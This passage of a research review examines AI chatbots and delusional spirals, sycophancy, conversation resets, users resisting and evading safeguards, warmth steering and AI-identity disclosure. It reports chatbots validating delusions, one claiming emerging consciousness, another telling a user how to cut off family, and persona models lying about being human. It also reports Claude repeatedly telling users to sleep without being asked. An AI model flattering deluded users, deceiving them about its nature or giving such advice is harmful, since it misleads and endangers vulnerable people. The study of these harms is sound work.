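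*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) covers more cases in less detail. It analysed 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group. About half came from the affected person and the rest mostly from relatives and partners. Clinicians found clear signs of delusions in 102 reports. In 50 of those, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs, and in 47, the person believed that AI was conscious. About a third of all 185 people had a psychiatric diagnosis beforehand, but only 5.9% had been diagnosed with a psychotic disorder.

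Only eight reports mentioned recovery, so the largest set of cases contains almost nothing about what ends a spiral. The other 177 people did not necessarily stay ill, because the group did not collect outcomes systematically and some people wrote in while still unwell.

Nobody knows how common delusional spirals are. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 630,000 people out of 900 million. Many of them would presumably have these symptoms without ChatGPT.

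### Why a vague warning may only slow a spiral

This example, with invented numbers, shows how much a warning has to achieve. Suppose a user thinks an idea has a 1% chance of being true. An honest chatbot would agree with true ideas 80% of the time and false ones 20% of the time. The user's chatbot always agrees, so its agreement is no evidence that the idea is true.

An unwarned user assumes that the chatbot is honest. An honest chatbot is four times as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one (80% divided by 20%), so each agreement should multiply the user's odds that the idea is true by four. Five agreements multiply the odds by 1,024, which raises a 1% chance (odds of 1 to 99) to about 91% (odds of 1,024 to 99).

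Suppose a warning persuades the user that half the chatbot's replies are automatic agreement and the other half are honest. The user would then expect agreement 90% of the time if the idea is true (50% automatic, plus 80% of the other half) and 60% of the time if it is false. Each agreement would multiply the odds that the idea is true by only 1.5, but the user would still be 97% sure after 20 agreements.

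| What the user believes about the chatbot | After 5 replies | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is honest | 91% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Half its replies are automatic agreement | 7% | 37% | 97% |
| Nine in ten are automatic | 1.4% | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| All are automatic | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Only the user who knows that every agreement is automatic stays at 1%. Even someone who thinks nine replies in ten are automatic would reach 91% after about 110 replies. By comparison, the 19 people in the chat logs averaged more than 20,000 messages each, counting both sides. A user warned that the chatbot "may" agree with mistaken users still counts each agreement as some evidence, and over a long enough conversation that evidence can add up to near certainty.

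The illustration is unfair to warned users because their opinion of the chatbot never changes. After 20 agreements in a row, a sensible person might start to wonder whether it ever disagrees. The users also treat each reply as separate evidence, when 20 replies from one chatbot are closer to one expert repeating the same opinion. A warning that explained this might help more than one that only mentioned a tendency to agree.

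### Warned users who learn from experience

Chandra and colleagues simulated users who can grow suspicious. Each user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one, and states an opinion in each of 100 rounds. An impartial bot replies with a random relevant fact, while a sycophantic bot replies with whatever would most strengthen the opinion the user just stated, inventing it if necessary. The researchers varied how often the bot was sycophantic and ran 10,000 conversations at each rate. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim.

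Users who assumed the bot was impartial almost never spiralled when it was, but half did when it was always sycophantic. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, significantly more of them spiralled than with an impartial bot.

Warned users knew exactly how a sycophantic bot chooses its replies, but had to work out during the conversation how often it was being sycophantic. They spiralled far less than unwarned users. However, when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, they still spiralled significantly more often than users of an impartial bot. Above 50%, the risk fell because users noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the bot. Companies that reduce their chatbots' flattery from very frequent to occasional could therefore make spirals more likely among warned users, because occasional flattery is harder to spot.

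Stopping the bot from inventing things helped unwarned users but did not remove the risk, since the bot could still pick true facts that suited them. For warned users, a bot restricted to true facts was more dangerous than one that made things up, because its bias was harder to detect. A warning that chatbots "can make mistakes" therefore misses part of the problem, because someone could check every fact, find them all correct and still be badly misled.

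The simulation probably overstates how well a real warning would work, because its simulated users reason perfectly, have no stake in the answer and fully understand the bot's strategy. Torres and Brooks both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiralling. The sycophancy banners that Ibrahim and colleagues tested lowered people's trust in a chatbot without clearly reducing its influence, even when people were discussing an ordinary quarrel. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support, and some carried on despite recognising that the validation was one-sided.

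The simulated users also chose which opinion to state with some randomness, so they sometimes argued against the one they thought more likely at the time and could notice that the bot agreed with both sides. A deluded person may not discover this, because someone who is sure of a theory rarely argues against it. A warning could suggest doing so, for instance by opening a new conversation, presenting the theory as a stranger's and asking for the strongest objections. No study described here has tested that advice.

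### What a long history does to a chatbot's replies

The case for a fresh conversation depends on whether the old one was making the chatbot's replies worse. Nicholls and colleagues tested this with a fictional user called Lee, who is depressed and withdrawn and comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. A researcher played Lee in a 116-turn conversation with ChatGPT. By the end, ChatGPT was calling itself "Anima" and claiming to be developing consciousness, and Lee thought he could edit reality.

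The team then gave five models the same worrying messages, such as a plan to stop taking psychiatric medication. Each model received the messages with no conversation history, with the first 50 turns or with all 116. Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 on risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion as true, and on safe ones, such as challenging it. The raters did not know which model had written each reply.

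GPT-4o's average risk score was 0.77 with no conversation history, 1.50 with half of it and 2.12 with all of it. When asked about consciousness, it denied being conscious with no history but described itself as an emerging mind with the full history. Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier with more history. This makes it more plausible that Gemini's lack of history helped Brooks, though he used an earlier version.

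A fresh conversation would not have helped much with Grok 4.1 Fast, which scored 1.65 with no history. When Lee proposed cutting off his family, it told him how. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant responded more safely when they had the history, apparently because it gave them more evidence that Lee was unwell. They could also refer to the existing relationship when urging him to get help. With models like these, a reset could remove the information that prompts them to step in.

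This study comes closest to testing resets, but it tested models rather than people. It used one invented history, and each model usually answered each message only once. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current chatbots.

Newer models look less safe when they are tested on real histories. *DelusionEval* (2026), by Moore, Mock and colleagues, took excerpts of up to 20 messages from the chat logs of 18 people who had spiralled, and had other models write the next reply. When a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, 30.0% of replies failed to discourage self-harm, and this rose to 41.1% when another 350 earlier messages were included. Longer histories also led GPT-5.4 to produce more delusional replies, although its close predecessor had become safer with Lee's history. Lee's messages were written to contain obvious warning signs, but such signs may be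 harder to spot among hundreds of real messages.

Adding 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points, even after the researchers accounted for how often the chatbot had already given such replies. It had no clear effect on their measure of sycophancy. The harm from a long history may therefore come less from extra flattery than from the model treating a strange premise as settled. Even cutting the history from 350 extra messages to none would prevent only about a quarter of the failures to discourage self-harm.

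Saved memory may have a similar effect, but the evidence is weaker. MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study that collected two weeks of people's everyday conversations with a chatbot. Features that personalise replies often made models more likely to agree with the user or mirror their views. The study covered personal advice and politics, not delusions such as the belief that the universe is fake.

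*DelusionEval* did not test saved memory, but memory from other conversations is one possible reason for a gap in its results. GPT-4o gave delusional replies 50.3% of the time when the researchers reran it, compared with 86.2% in the original excerpts, most of which also came from GPT-4o. However, the researchers had picked those excerpts because the original replies were harmful, so a rerun would probably have produced fewer delusional replies anyway.

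The dates in Morrin's reports provide very little evidence about whether memory contributes to harm. Harm most often began between April and September 2025, and ChatGPT gained memory across conversations that April. But an unusually sycophantic version of GPT-4o appeared in the same month, and chatbot use was growing throughout the period. The support group also began collecting reports in August 2025, when people would naturally have written about recent events.

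### What a fresh conversation leaves in place

A user who starts a new conversation still holds the old belief. In the illustration, an unwarned user who has reached 91% confidence takes it into the next conversation. If the new chatbot is honest and disagrees once, the user's confidence falls to 72%. It takes five disagreements in a row to bring it back to 1%. If the new chatbot agrees with everything, like the old one, the reset doesn't help. In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, the bot has no memory at all, and users still spiral.

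The chat logs show that a user can start hundreds of new conversations and still be deluded. The logs contain 4,761 conversations, about 250 per person, and half of them had 14 messages or fewer. This does not show that resets are useless, because some conversations were very long and saved memory may have linked the short ones. People who stopped believing when they opened a new conversation would also be unlikely to appear in a study of severe cases.

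Some of these users devised rituals and coded messages to restore "their" chatbot in a new conversation and check that it was still the same one. One asked the chatbot to write a message that would preserve its personality despite its safeguards, then pasted it into several conversations and kept refining it. The chatbot told this user that the message had produced "emergent behavior", so trying to undo the reset gave the user further evidence for the delusion.

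Saved notes can bring a delusional premise into a new conversation even if the user doesn't repeat it. If the app has stored that someone "is developing a new theory of physics", the chatbot may treat the theory as a serious project from the start. A reset meant to interrupt a spiral would need to cover saved notes and old transcripts as well as the current conversation, without deleting signs that the user is at risk.

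New York's coming memory limit is badly suited to stopping delusional spirals. It covers health, well-being and personal matters, so an operator could argue that a theory about mathematics falls outside it. It also mainly protects minors, and only 13 of the 185 people in Morrin's reports were under 18.

Forcing a reset on someone who believes the chatbot is conscious could be dangerous, because they could see it as murder. Moore and colleagues found that many users in the chat logs feared that their companion would be erased, and that this fear seemed to feed delusions about AI companies. One user believed a company had killed his AI girlfriend and talked about killing its staff in return. A voluntary second opinion from a different chatbot, or from a person who knows the subject, carries less of this risk because it leaves the original conversation intact.

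### How researchers could test resets

No study appears to have tested a reset on people with delusions. Researchers could get a first answer from the existing chat logs by comparing how often users and chatbots expressed delusional beliefs at the end of one conversation and at the start of the next. They would also need to check whether any drop lasted and whether saved memory was on. Users choose when to start a new conversation, perhaps because they already have doubts, so a drop would not prove that the reset caused it.

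An operator could run an experiment without leading anyone into a delusion. Once a conversation became very long, the app could offer a random half of users a fresh one without saved memory, while everyone kept the usual safeguards. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, the operator would need roughly 500,000 people in each group to reliably detect a one-fifth drop in that rate. ChatGPT has far more users than that. The operator would also have to follow up directly with some participants, because a person who stops mentioning a belief to a chatbot may still hold it.

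## Why do users resist these measures, and how do they get around them?

Users have repeatedly objected in public when a company shortened their conversations, replaced a model or changed how a chatbot responds to emotion. Companies made several of these changes for reasons other than attachment, but the reactions still suggest how users might respond to a deliberate safeguard.

### Bing's five turns

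In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot insulted some early users and professed its love to others. Microsoft responded by limiting users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is a question and a reply. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explains that very long sessions could confuse the model, so users had to clear the context after each session. The cap therefore combined friction with a memory reset, although Microsoft wanted to control the chatbot's behaviour rather than users' feelings.

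Microsoft played down the effect of its five-turn cap on Bing chats by noting that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But five turns make only ten messages, so the cap could have cut short many more than 1% of conversations. Users complained on social media, and Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* reports that many missed the chatbot's eccentricities.

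Microsoft soon relaxed its limits. Endicott, in *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*, reports that it raised them to six turns per conversation and 60 a day the following week. Tech News Day's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) reports limits of 20 and 200 by the end of March, which allowed conversations four times as long as six weeks earlier. Complaints may not have been the only reason, since Microsoft was also improving the model during this time.

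### GPT-4o goes, returns and goes again

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and one student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours after requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

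The reprieve lasted about six months. When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's final retirement, it said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It added that newer models now let users adjust warmth and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that is a share of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users, it is about 900,000 people. Users had two weeks' notice. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that they revolted again, partly over the new model's colder personality, but OpenAI still retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026.

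The first removal was mainly a product upgrade. But OpenAI also listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements, so users had some reason to think the company disapproved of their bond with the old model.

### Changes in the middle of a conversation

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that sends some ChatGPT messages to a different model than the one the user chose. The Decoder reports that OpenAI first described this routing as a safeguard for "acute distress", then extended it to sensitive or emotional topics. In a statement reproduced in Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the switch was temporary and applied to single messages, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

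Someone who had chosen GPT-4o for its warmth could be switched to another model just when they were upset. The Decoder also reports that the triggers often seemed minor, such as venting about work or describing violence in Dungeons & Dragons. One subscriber quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* complained of "secret safety routers" and said the menu for choosing a model had become "UI theater". Turley defended the routing. OpenAI later promised to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses", but did not say the routing would end.

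Anthropic's "long conversation reminder" caused a similar dispute in 2025. It instructed the chatbot, Claude, whereas the reminders New York requires are addressed to the user. Fitzgerald's *The Long Conversation Problem* quotes passages telling Claude to skip flattery, evaluate claims critically and avoid reinforcing a user's beliefs if it noticed signs of mania or psychosis. Users could read these instructions in Claude's displayed reasoning. Fitzgerald compares this to overhearing a restaurant manager tell your waiter to stop being friendly because you have stayed too long.

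A petition asked Anthropic to remove the reminder. Codependent AI, a site run by a Claude user and her AI companion, relays reports that Anthropic toned it down considerably after this pressure.

Fitzgerald wants safeguards like this to run invisibly, but the ChatGPT subscribers were angry that the routing was hidden. Users can evidently resent a safeguard whether it is visible or hidden. Hiding it seems worse, because people cannot contest a change they don't know about. Fitzgerald also recommends explaining changes to users and getting their consent, which is impossible if the safeguard is invisible.

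### What the Keep4o posts say

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed relational attachment, such as calling GPT-4o a friend, and 13% expressed practical dependence, such as relying on it for work. Around 6% expressed both. Most posts fitted none of Lai's ten categories, but about two-thirds of those that fitted at least one expressed attachment.

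Loss of choice was a central complaint. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were more likely than other posts to use the language of rights (28% against 15%), but not clearly more likely to use the language of grief. Among the 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% made claims about rights. This link is partly due to overlap in meaning, since saying that a company forced a change on someone is already close to making a claim about rights.

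*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers a longer period of the movement, using 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent alternative. A post could count towards two reasons. Slightly more posts demanded accountability from OpenAI (12,748) than access to the model (11,613), so restoring GPT-4o would not have satisfied everyone.

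These figures are approximate. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model people were campaigning for, sorted the posts, and Wu has so far checked only how it coded the reasons, using 200 posts and one human coder.

The mix of complaints also seems to vary by language. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from the first two days after the removal. Attachment appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones, which contained more jokes, insults and criticism of OpenAI. Naito attributes this difference to Japanese users seeing themselves more through their relationships. It could also mean that different kinds of people post about ChatGPT in the two languages.

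Naito's English figure is higher than Lai's 27%, even though the periods overlap. Naito put ambiguous posts in the more emotional category, which would raise the share. These studies show that attachment was a common theme in the protest, but none of them measures how common it is among ChatGPT users.

### Four complaints that need different answers

Some users call these measures paternalistic and say a company has no business deciding what is good for an adult. One of Lai's posters compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who takes away a child's plate. Even an accidental measure can provoke this complaint. Fortune's *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (2026) reports that nobody, including Anthropic, seemed to fully understand why Claude kept giving this advice. Gadget Review's *Anthropic Explains Why AI Bot Claude Tells Users To Go To Sleep* adds that the advice often came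 in the daytime, and that some users suspected Anthropic of trying to save on computing costs, though there is no evidence for this. Users who are told to sleep in the middle of the day have a good reason to ignore the next break prompt.

Others object because a measure disrupts their work. A creative professional in Lai's sample called losing GPT-4o without notice "a huge blow to business". One user Fitzgerald quotes said every long conversation with Claude had turned into a discussion of the reminders. These people may have no emotional bond for the measure to weaken, in which case it only gets in their way. Exempting work would be difficult, though, because some people use the same chatbot for both work and companionship.

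Some users also resent measures that imply they are ill. Someone developing an unusual theory with Claude could read an instruction to watch for psychosis and conclude that Anthropic thought them unstable. Fitzgerald says this makes people doubt themselves, but cites only users' complaints, not measurements. In Wu's collection, 3,563 posts objected to stigmatising portrayals, including portrayals of users as addicted or delusional. An OpenAI employee had also posted that GPT-4o was badly aligned and "I hope it dies soon", which probably added to the resentment.

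Some users also grieve, as people did after earlier changes to companion apps. One user regretted having had no chance to say goodbye to "Hugh", their name for GPT-4o.

Advance notice could help with grief and disrupted work, but it doesn't address the objection that these measures are paternalistic. Letting people opt out would address it, but would leave anyone too dependent to accept the limit unprotected. Changing the wording could make a measure less insulting, but it would still be just as much of an imposition.

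### Is the protest a symptom?

Some people see the protest as a sign of the dependence that a safeguard should address. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, relay one researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which makes their attachment a safety concern. Naito similarly argues that once users see a model as a companion, even safety changes become commercially and politically difficult.

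Keeman and Keeman also tested the protesters' claim that newer models had lost their empathy. They sent the same scripted messages to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini in 14 emotional scenarios, and an automated system scored the 2,100 replies. Average empathy scores ranged from 8.73 to 8.83 out of 10, with no significant difference between the models. GPT-5-mini was better at detecting crises (9.20 against GPT-4o's 8.41) but more likely to give advice that should come from a professional.

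This does not show that the protesters imagined the change. The scripted users had no shared history with the models, and GPT-5-mini is not the main GPT-5 model that replaced GPT-4o. The scores were also so close to the maximum that a difference in warmth would be hard to detect.

The crisis-detection results matter more for deciding whether to replace a model. In a scenario about a minor who self-harms, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for crisis detection during the early disclosures, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. A company could have good reason to retire a model like GPT-4o whether its users are dependent on it or just fond of it.

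Companies cannot tell from protest alone whether a user is dependent on a chatbot. Someone who has lost control of their use would object to losing GPT-4o, but so would someone who enjoys its company and has plenty of friends, or a designer who needs it for work. A short post about missing GPT-4o rarely shows which of them wrote it. If companies treat protest as proof of dependence and silence as consent, no reaction could count against a measure.

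To separate these explanations, researchers could survey users before a planned change, asking how well they control their chatbot use, how well they sleep and what other support they have. If protest is a symptom, users who later protest should have scored worse than equally heavy users who don't.

### People who want to stop

Protesters are a self-selected minority. The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, and those Wu studied came from 6,270. If about 900,000 people were still choosing GPT-4o each day in early 2026, the accounts in Wu's study would equal less than 1% of that number.

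People on other forums have the opposite complaint. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, analysed two Reddit communities, one about the dangers of AI and one for people who feel addicted to chatbots. They classed 176 posts as mainly about addiction, dependency or displaced relationships, and another 153 as about relapse, recovery and support. In the survey of Character.AI users for *The Rise of AI Companions*, one person admitted to talking to a character at night "when I should be asleep". People like this might welcome a limit, but these sources can't show how many there are either.

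No survey appears to have asked a representative sample of companion users whether they want reminders or breaks. The closest evidence comes from *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026), which gave 45 frequent users of ChatGPT or Claude a browser extension for two weeks. A separate language model checked each reply for problems such as sycophancy or claims to have human feelings. The extension hid its warnings in the first week and showed them in the second.

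Participants rated 67% of 647 visible warnings as helpful, and 44 of the 45 said the tool had made them more aware of possible harms. One participant stopped "putting so much emotion" into messages after noticing how much the chatbot flattered them. But across the group, greater awareness did not necessarily visibly change behaviour, and some people complained about irrelevant or repeated warnings.

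These participants had volunteered, could pause the tool and earned up to $100, partly for rating the warnings. Their approval suggests that people will tolerate warnings they control, but they may not accept a cap that someone else imposes.

### Taking the companion elsewhere

In 1970, the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to a declining service: leaving it ("exit") and complaining to change it ("voice"). The Keep4o posts were mostly complaints. Only 2.3% of the posts Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives. Lai also found few stories of users moving elsewhere, and suggests that many saw their companion as inseparable from the model. One user wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." But people who had settled in with another chatbot had little reason to keep posting under #keep4o, so these findings probably understate how many left.

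Users could get around GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT by using the model through a different app. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, expected some users to move to outside apps that reached GPT-4o through OpenAI's developer interface. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that this access continued after February 2026. But Wu notes that a few days after the retirement, OpenAI withdrew the version closest to the one in ChatGPT, and the most recent fixed version still available dates from November 2024.

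Users can also move the relationship to a different model, as Soulmate's users prepared to do when that app closed. Codependent AI describes people coming to Claude in February 2026 with companions they had built on GPT-4o. Users can undo a memory reset by giving a copy of the companion saved notes on their shared past, though the copy may still feel wrong, as it would have to Rui's owner.

Some people want a companion that no company can change. In Wu's collection, 976 posts called for long-term preservation or independent use, for instance by releasing the model for people to run themselves. A companion run on a user's own computer would have no operator to show reminders or enforce a cap.

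Evasion weakens voluntary measures most, because a company's cap applies only to its own product. If users switch to a competitor, the company loses money without protecting them. Companies can also back down quickly. Microsoft soon raised its caps on Bing conversations, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o within a day of removing it. Character.AI did go through with its limits for minors, but it was facing lawsuits.

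A law that covers every operator reduces this pressure, since competitors must follow the same rule. But people can still split their time between apps. Someone who talks to a companion in one app for two hours and then to another in a second app for two hours would not reach New York's three-hour reminder in either.

Workarounds take effort, so many casual users probably won't bother. The people most willing to rebuild a companion are likely to be the most attached to it, so a limit could reduce average use without helping the people it was meant for. An operator that looked only at its own records would also count users who had moved to another app as having stopped.

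## Does changing how the chatbot behaves do more than warning the user?

Operators can also change the chatbot itself, so that it flatters less, stops claiming to have feelings or encourages users to rely on other people too. New York's second law takes this approach for minors. These changes take effect even if users ignore or dismiss every notice. The best evidence that they affect attachment comes from the four-week trial in which Kirk and colleagues also switched memory on and off.

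### Turning warmth up and down

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk and colleagues varied how hard a chatbot tried to form a relationship with the user. The relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed emotion, claimed to have had their own experiences and showed a personal interest in the user. The relationship-avoiding versions were formal and impersonal.

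The researchers controlled this with a steering vector. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and processes them in a series of layers before it produces the next word. The researchers computed the steering vector, another list of numbers called v, from thousands of pairs of warm and cold replies. Adding v to the activations at one layer makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes cold ones more likely. The steered model replaces that layer's activations, h, with h + λv, where the multiplier λ is the dose. A dose of 0 leaves the model unchanged, 0.5 adds half the vector, and −1 subtracts all of it.

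Written instructions can also make a chatbot warmer or colder, but users can override them by asking the chatbot to behave differently. In one test, a simulated user asked the chatbot partway through to behave more like a close friend or more like a tool. Models that relied on written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models shifted by less than 0.25 points. If an operator only adds "be less affectionate" to a companion's instructions, its most attached users may therefore be able to undo the change.

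The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B model, ranging from relationship-avoiding (−1) to relationship-seeking (+1), and to conversations about either personal matters or British politics. Averaged over the month, people with a relationship-seeking version were 6.0 points sadder on a 100-point scale when the week's conversations ended than people with a relationship-avoiding one. They also felt 10.3 points better understood, and at the end of the trial they rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship.

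However, people came to enjoy the relationship-seeking versions less. After the first conversation, they found these versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the difference was only 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" diverging from "liking", a pattern that researchers also see in addiction. Sadness at the end of the week rose in every group, slightly faster with warmer versions.

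The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the evidence that warmth increases attachment. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so it may reflect the ending more than a steadily growing bond. The faster rise with warmer versions was barely statistically significant. When offered extra time to say goodbye to the chatbot, 44 per cent of participants took it, but the rate did not differ significantly overall between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions.

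About 23% of participants grew sadder at the end of each week while enjoying the chatbot less. This pattern appeared in roughly 27% of people who discussed personal matters with a relationship-seeking version and 18% of those who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one. These two rates are calculated from the reported odds ratio of 1.70 and the reported difference of one extra case for every 11 people. The main analysis counted any rise in sadness and any fall in enjoyment, however small, so these people had not necessarily lost control of their use.

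Making the chatbot colder did not improve participants' emotional or social health on average. The relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups were about equal on both at the end of the month, and the confidence intervals rule out differences of more than about 0.1 standard deviations. There may have been little harm to prevent, since only 4% of participants had been using AI for companionship every day before the trial. The results show that an operator can reduce attachment by changing a chatbot's manner, but they don't show that this helps people who are dependent on the chatbot.

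### Why a little less warmth could backfire

People were most attached to the chatbot when its warmth was set to a dose of 0.5. At that dose, they also found it most engaging, saw it most as a friend and most wanted AI companionship in future. At the full dose, they liked the chatbot less and were less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost human.

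The effect of reducing warmth therefore depends on how warm the chatbot was to begin with. Cutting the dose from 1 to 0.5 would strengthen attachment by making an overbearing chatbot more likeable, while cutting it from 0.5 to 0 would weaken attachment. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and estimated that the median 2025 model was about as warm as Llama at a dose of 0.28. Making such a model less warm should reduce attachment, while making it warmer would bring it closer to the peak. The developers they name do not include Replika or Character.AI, whose characters may well be past the peak already.

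This is a reason to be careful with rules that ban only the most extreme displays of affection. A companion chatbot that can no longer declare undying love, but still jokes, expresses sympathy and asks about the user's day, might lose only the behaviour that puts people off.

However, with only five doses tested, the true peak could be some way above or below 0.5, and it probably differs between people. Someone who has chosen a virtual girlfriend may like far more affection from a chatbot than the average British adult does, so even a cut from 1 to 0.5 could weaken the bond.

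### Three weeks of flattery

Warmth and sycophancy tend to go together. When Kirk and colleagues raised the dose from −1.5 to +1.5 in a separate test, Llama's sycophancy score rose from 36.9% to 88.6%. Some of the attachment in their trial may therefore have come from the chatbot agreeing with users rather than from its warmth.

To isolate the effect of agreement, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, gave versions of GPT-4o the same instructions on tone and style and varied only how each responded to the user's views. A sycophantic version agreed, a neutral one presented several perspectives without taking sides, and a challenging one looked for flaws in the user's reasoning. For the neutral version, the model wrote a reply and a second pass removed any validating language. An operator could do the same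 without retraining its model.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to one of these versions or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about possibly unwise choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the sycophantic version became almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap between these two inclinations was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than among people with the neutral version (d = 0.19).

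People who used the sycophantic version were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7, d = 0.20). The researchers think that feeling easily understood by a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. In the neutral group, people felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the chatbot, but in the sycophantic group this lead was only 0.13. People with a smaller lead tended to be less satisfied, but the researchers did not randomise the lead, so this is weaker evidence than the difference between the groups.

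Flattery seems to have changed how people felt about their relationships, but the time they spent with others did not differ significantly between the two groups. The effects are small, and nobody knows whether they would grow over a year or eventually change how much people see others. But they did not depend on how strong people's social networks were, so a safeguard aimed only at isolated users would miss many of the people affected.

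People in this trial felt increasingly understood by both the sycophantic and the neutral chatbot, even though neither kept any memory between conversations, so a memory limit would not have prevented this.

### Which habits make a chatbot seem human

An operator has to know which of a chatbot's behaviours matter before changing them. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduces AnthroBench, a test that counts 14 human-like behaviours, including empathy, validation, claims to have a body and use of the word "I". One language model plays a user for five turns, and three others label the tested model's replies. A behaviour counts as present if at least two of the three detect it.

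The four models they tested, all from 2024, behaved much alike. They seldom claimed to have a body or a childhood but often validated the user and expressed empathy, most often in conversations about friendship or life coaching. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of first appearances came after the opening turn. A reply with one human-like behaviour made another more likely in the next reply. A regulator that checked only a chatbot's first answer would therefore miss much of this behaviour.

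The researchers then checked whether these counts matched what people perceive. They had 1,101 people talk for 10 to 20 minutes to a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that was instructed to show either many or few of the behaviours. Participants rated the version with many behaviours 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the other 3.25. Changing what a chatbot writes can therefore make it seem less human, but this experiment did not measure attachment. The experiment also changed many behaviours at once, so it cannot show which of them an operator should remove.

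*Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 kinds of change that could make a chatbot's replies seem less human. The list combines suggestions from earlier papers with edits by 350 people who were asked to rewrite chatbot replies for this purpose. Some changes are simple, such as deleting "I think" or "I totally get it". Others remove advice, opinions or questions about the user's views, or add a statement that an AI cannot do what the text describes.

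Several of these changes resemble New York's bans on personal opinions and unprompted questions about feelings, but there is little evidence that the changes work. Of the 11 earlier papers that proposed changes to chatbots' output, only five tested whether the changes reduced anthropomorphism, and Cheng and colleagues leave testing their own list to future research. Some edits could easily fail. For example, one participant changed "I was a teenager" to "I was a young AI", which still implies that the chatbot was once young.

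### Asking the chatbot what it is

A character's replies can also contradict the notice on the screen. In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) tested whether models disclose that they are AI when a user asks. They put 20 versions of the question to six text models under 35 sets of instructions and repeated each combination ten times, for 7,000 answers per model.

When told only to be a helpful assistant, most models admitted to being AI almost every time. When the instructions gave them a persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, the rate fell below 50% for most models, and telling them to stay in character reduced it further. When the instructions forbade models to say they were AI, every text model admitted it less than 1.5% of the time. Adding an instruction to always disclose when asked raised the rate, but it stayed below 25%.

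Some of these failures were evasions, but others were lies, such as "No, I'm Marcus—just a regular guy." The researchers tested only single questions, on models older than today's best. Still, companion apps normally use a persona, so they may be the least likely to give an honest answer to the users who most need one.

Gausen and colleagues want developers to train models to answer honestly, under any persona, when a user asks whether they are human. A character could still say yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", which they treat as a question about its role, but not to "Are you human?" This would spare people who enjoy role-play from repeated reminders and would help a confused user who thinks to ask. It would do little for someone who already knows the companion is software and so has no reason to ask. It is best seen as a protection against deception, and it may also stop a character from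 undermining the notices that the law requires.

### When the user pushes for more

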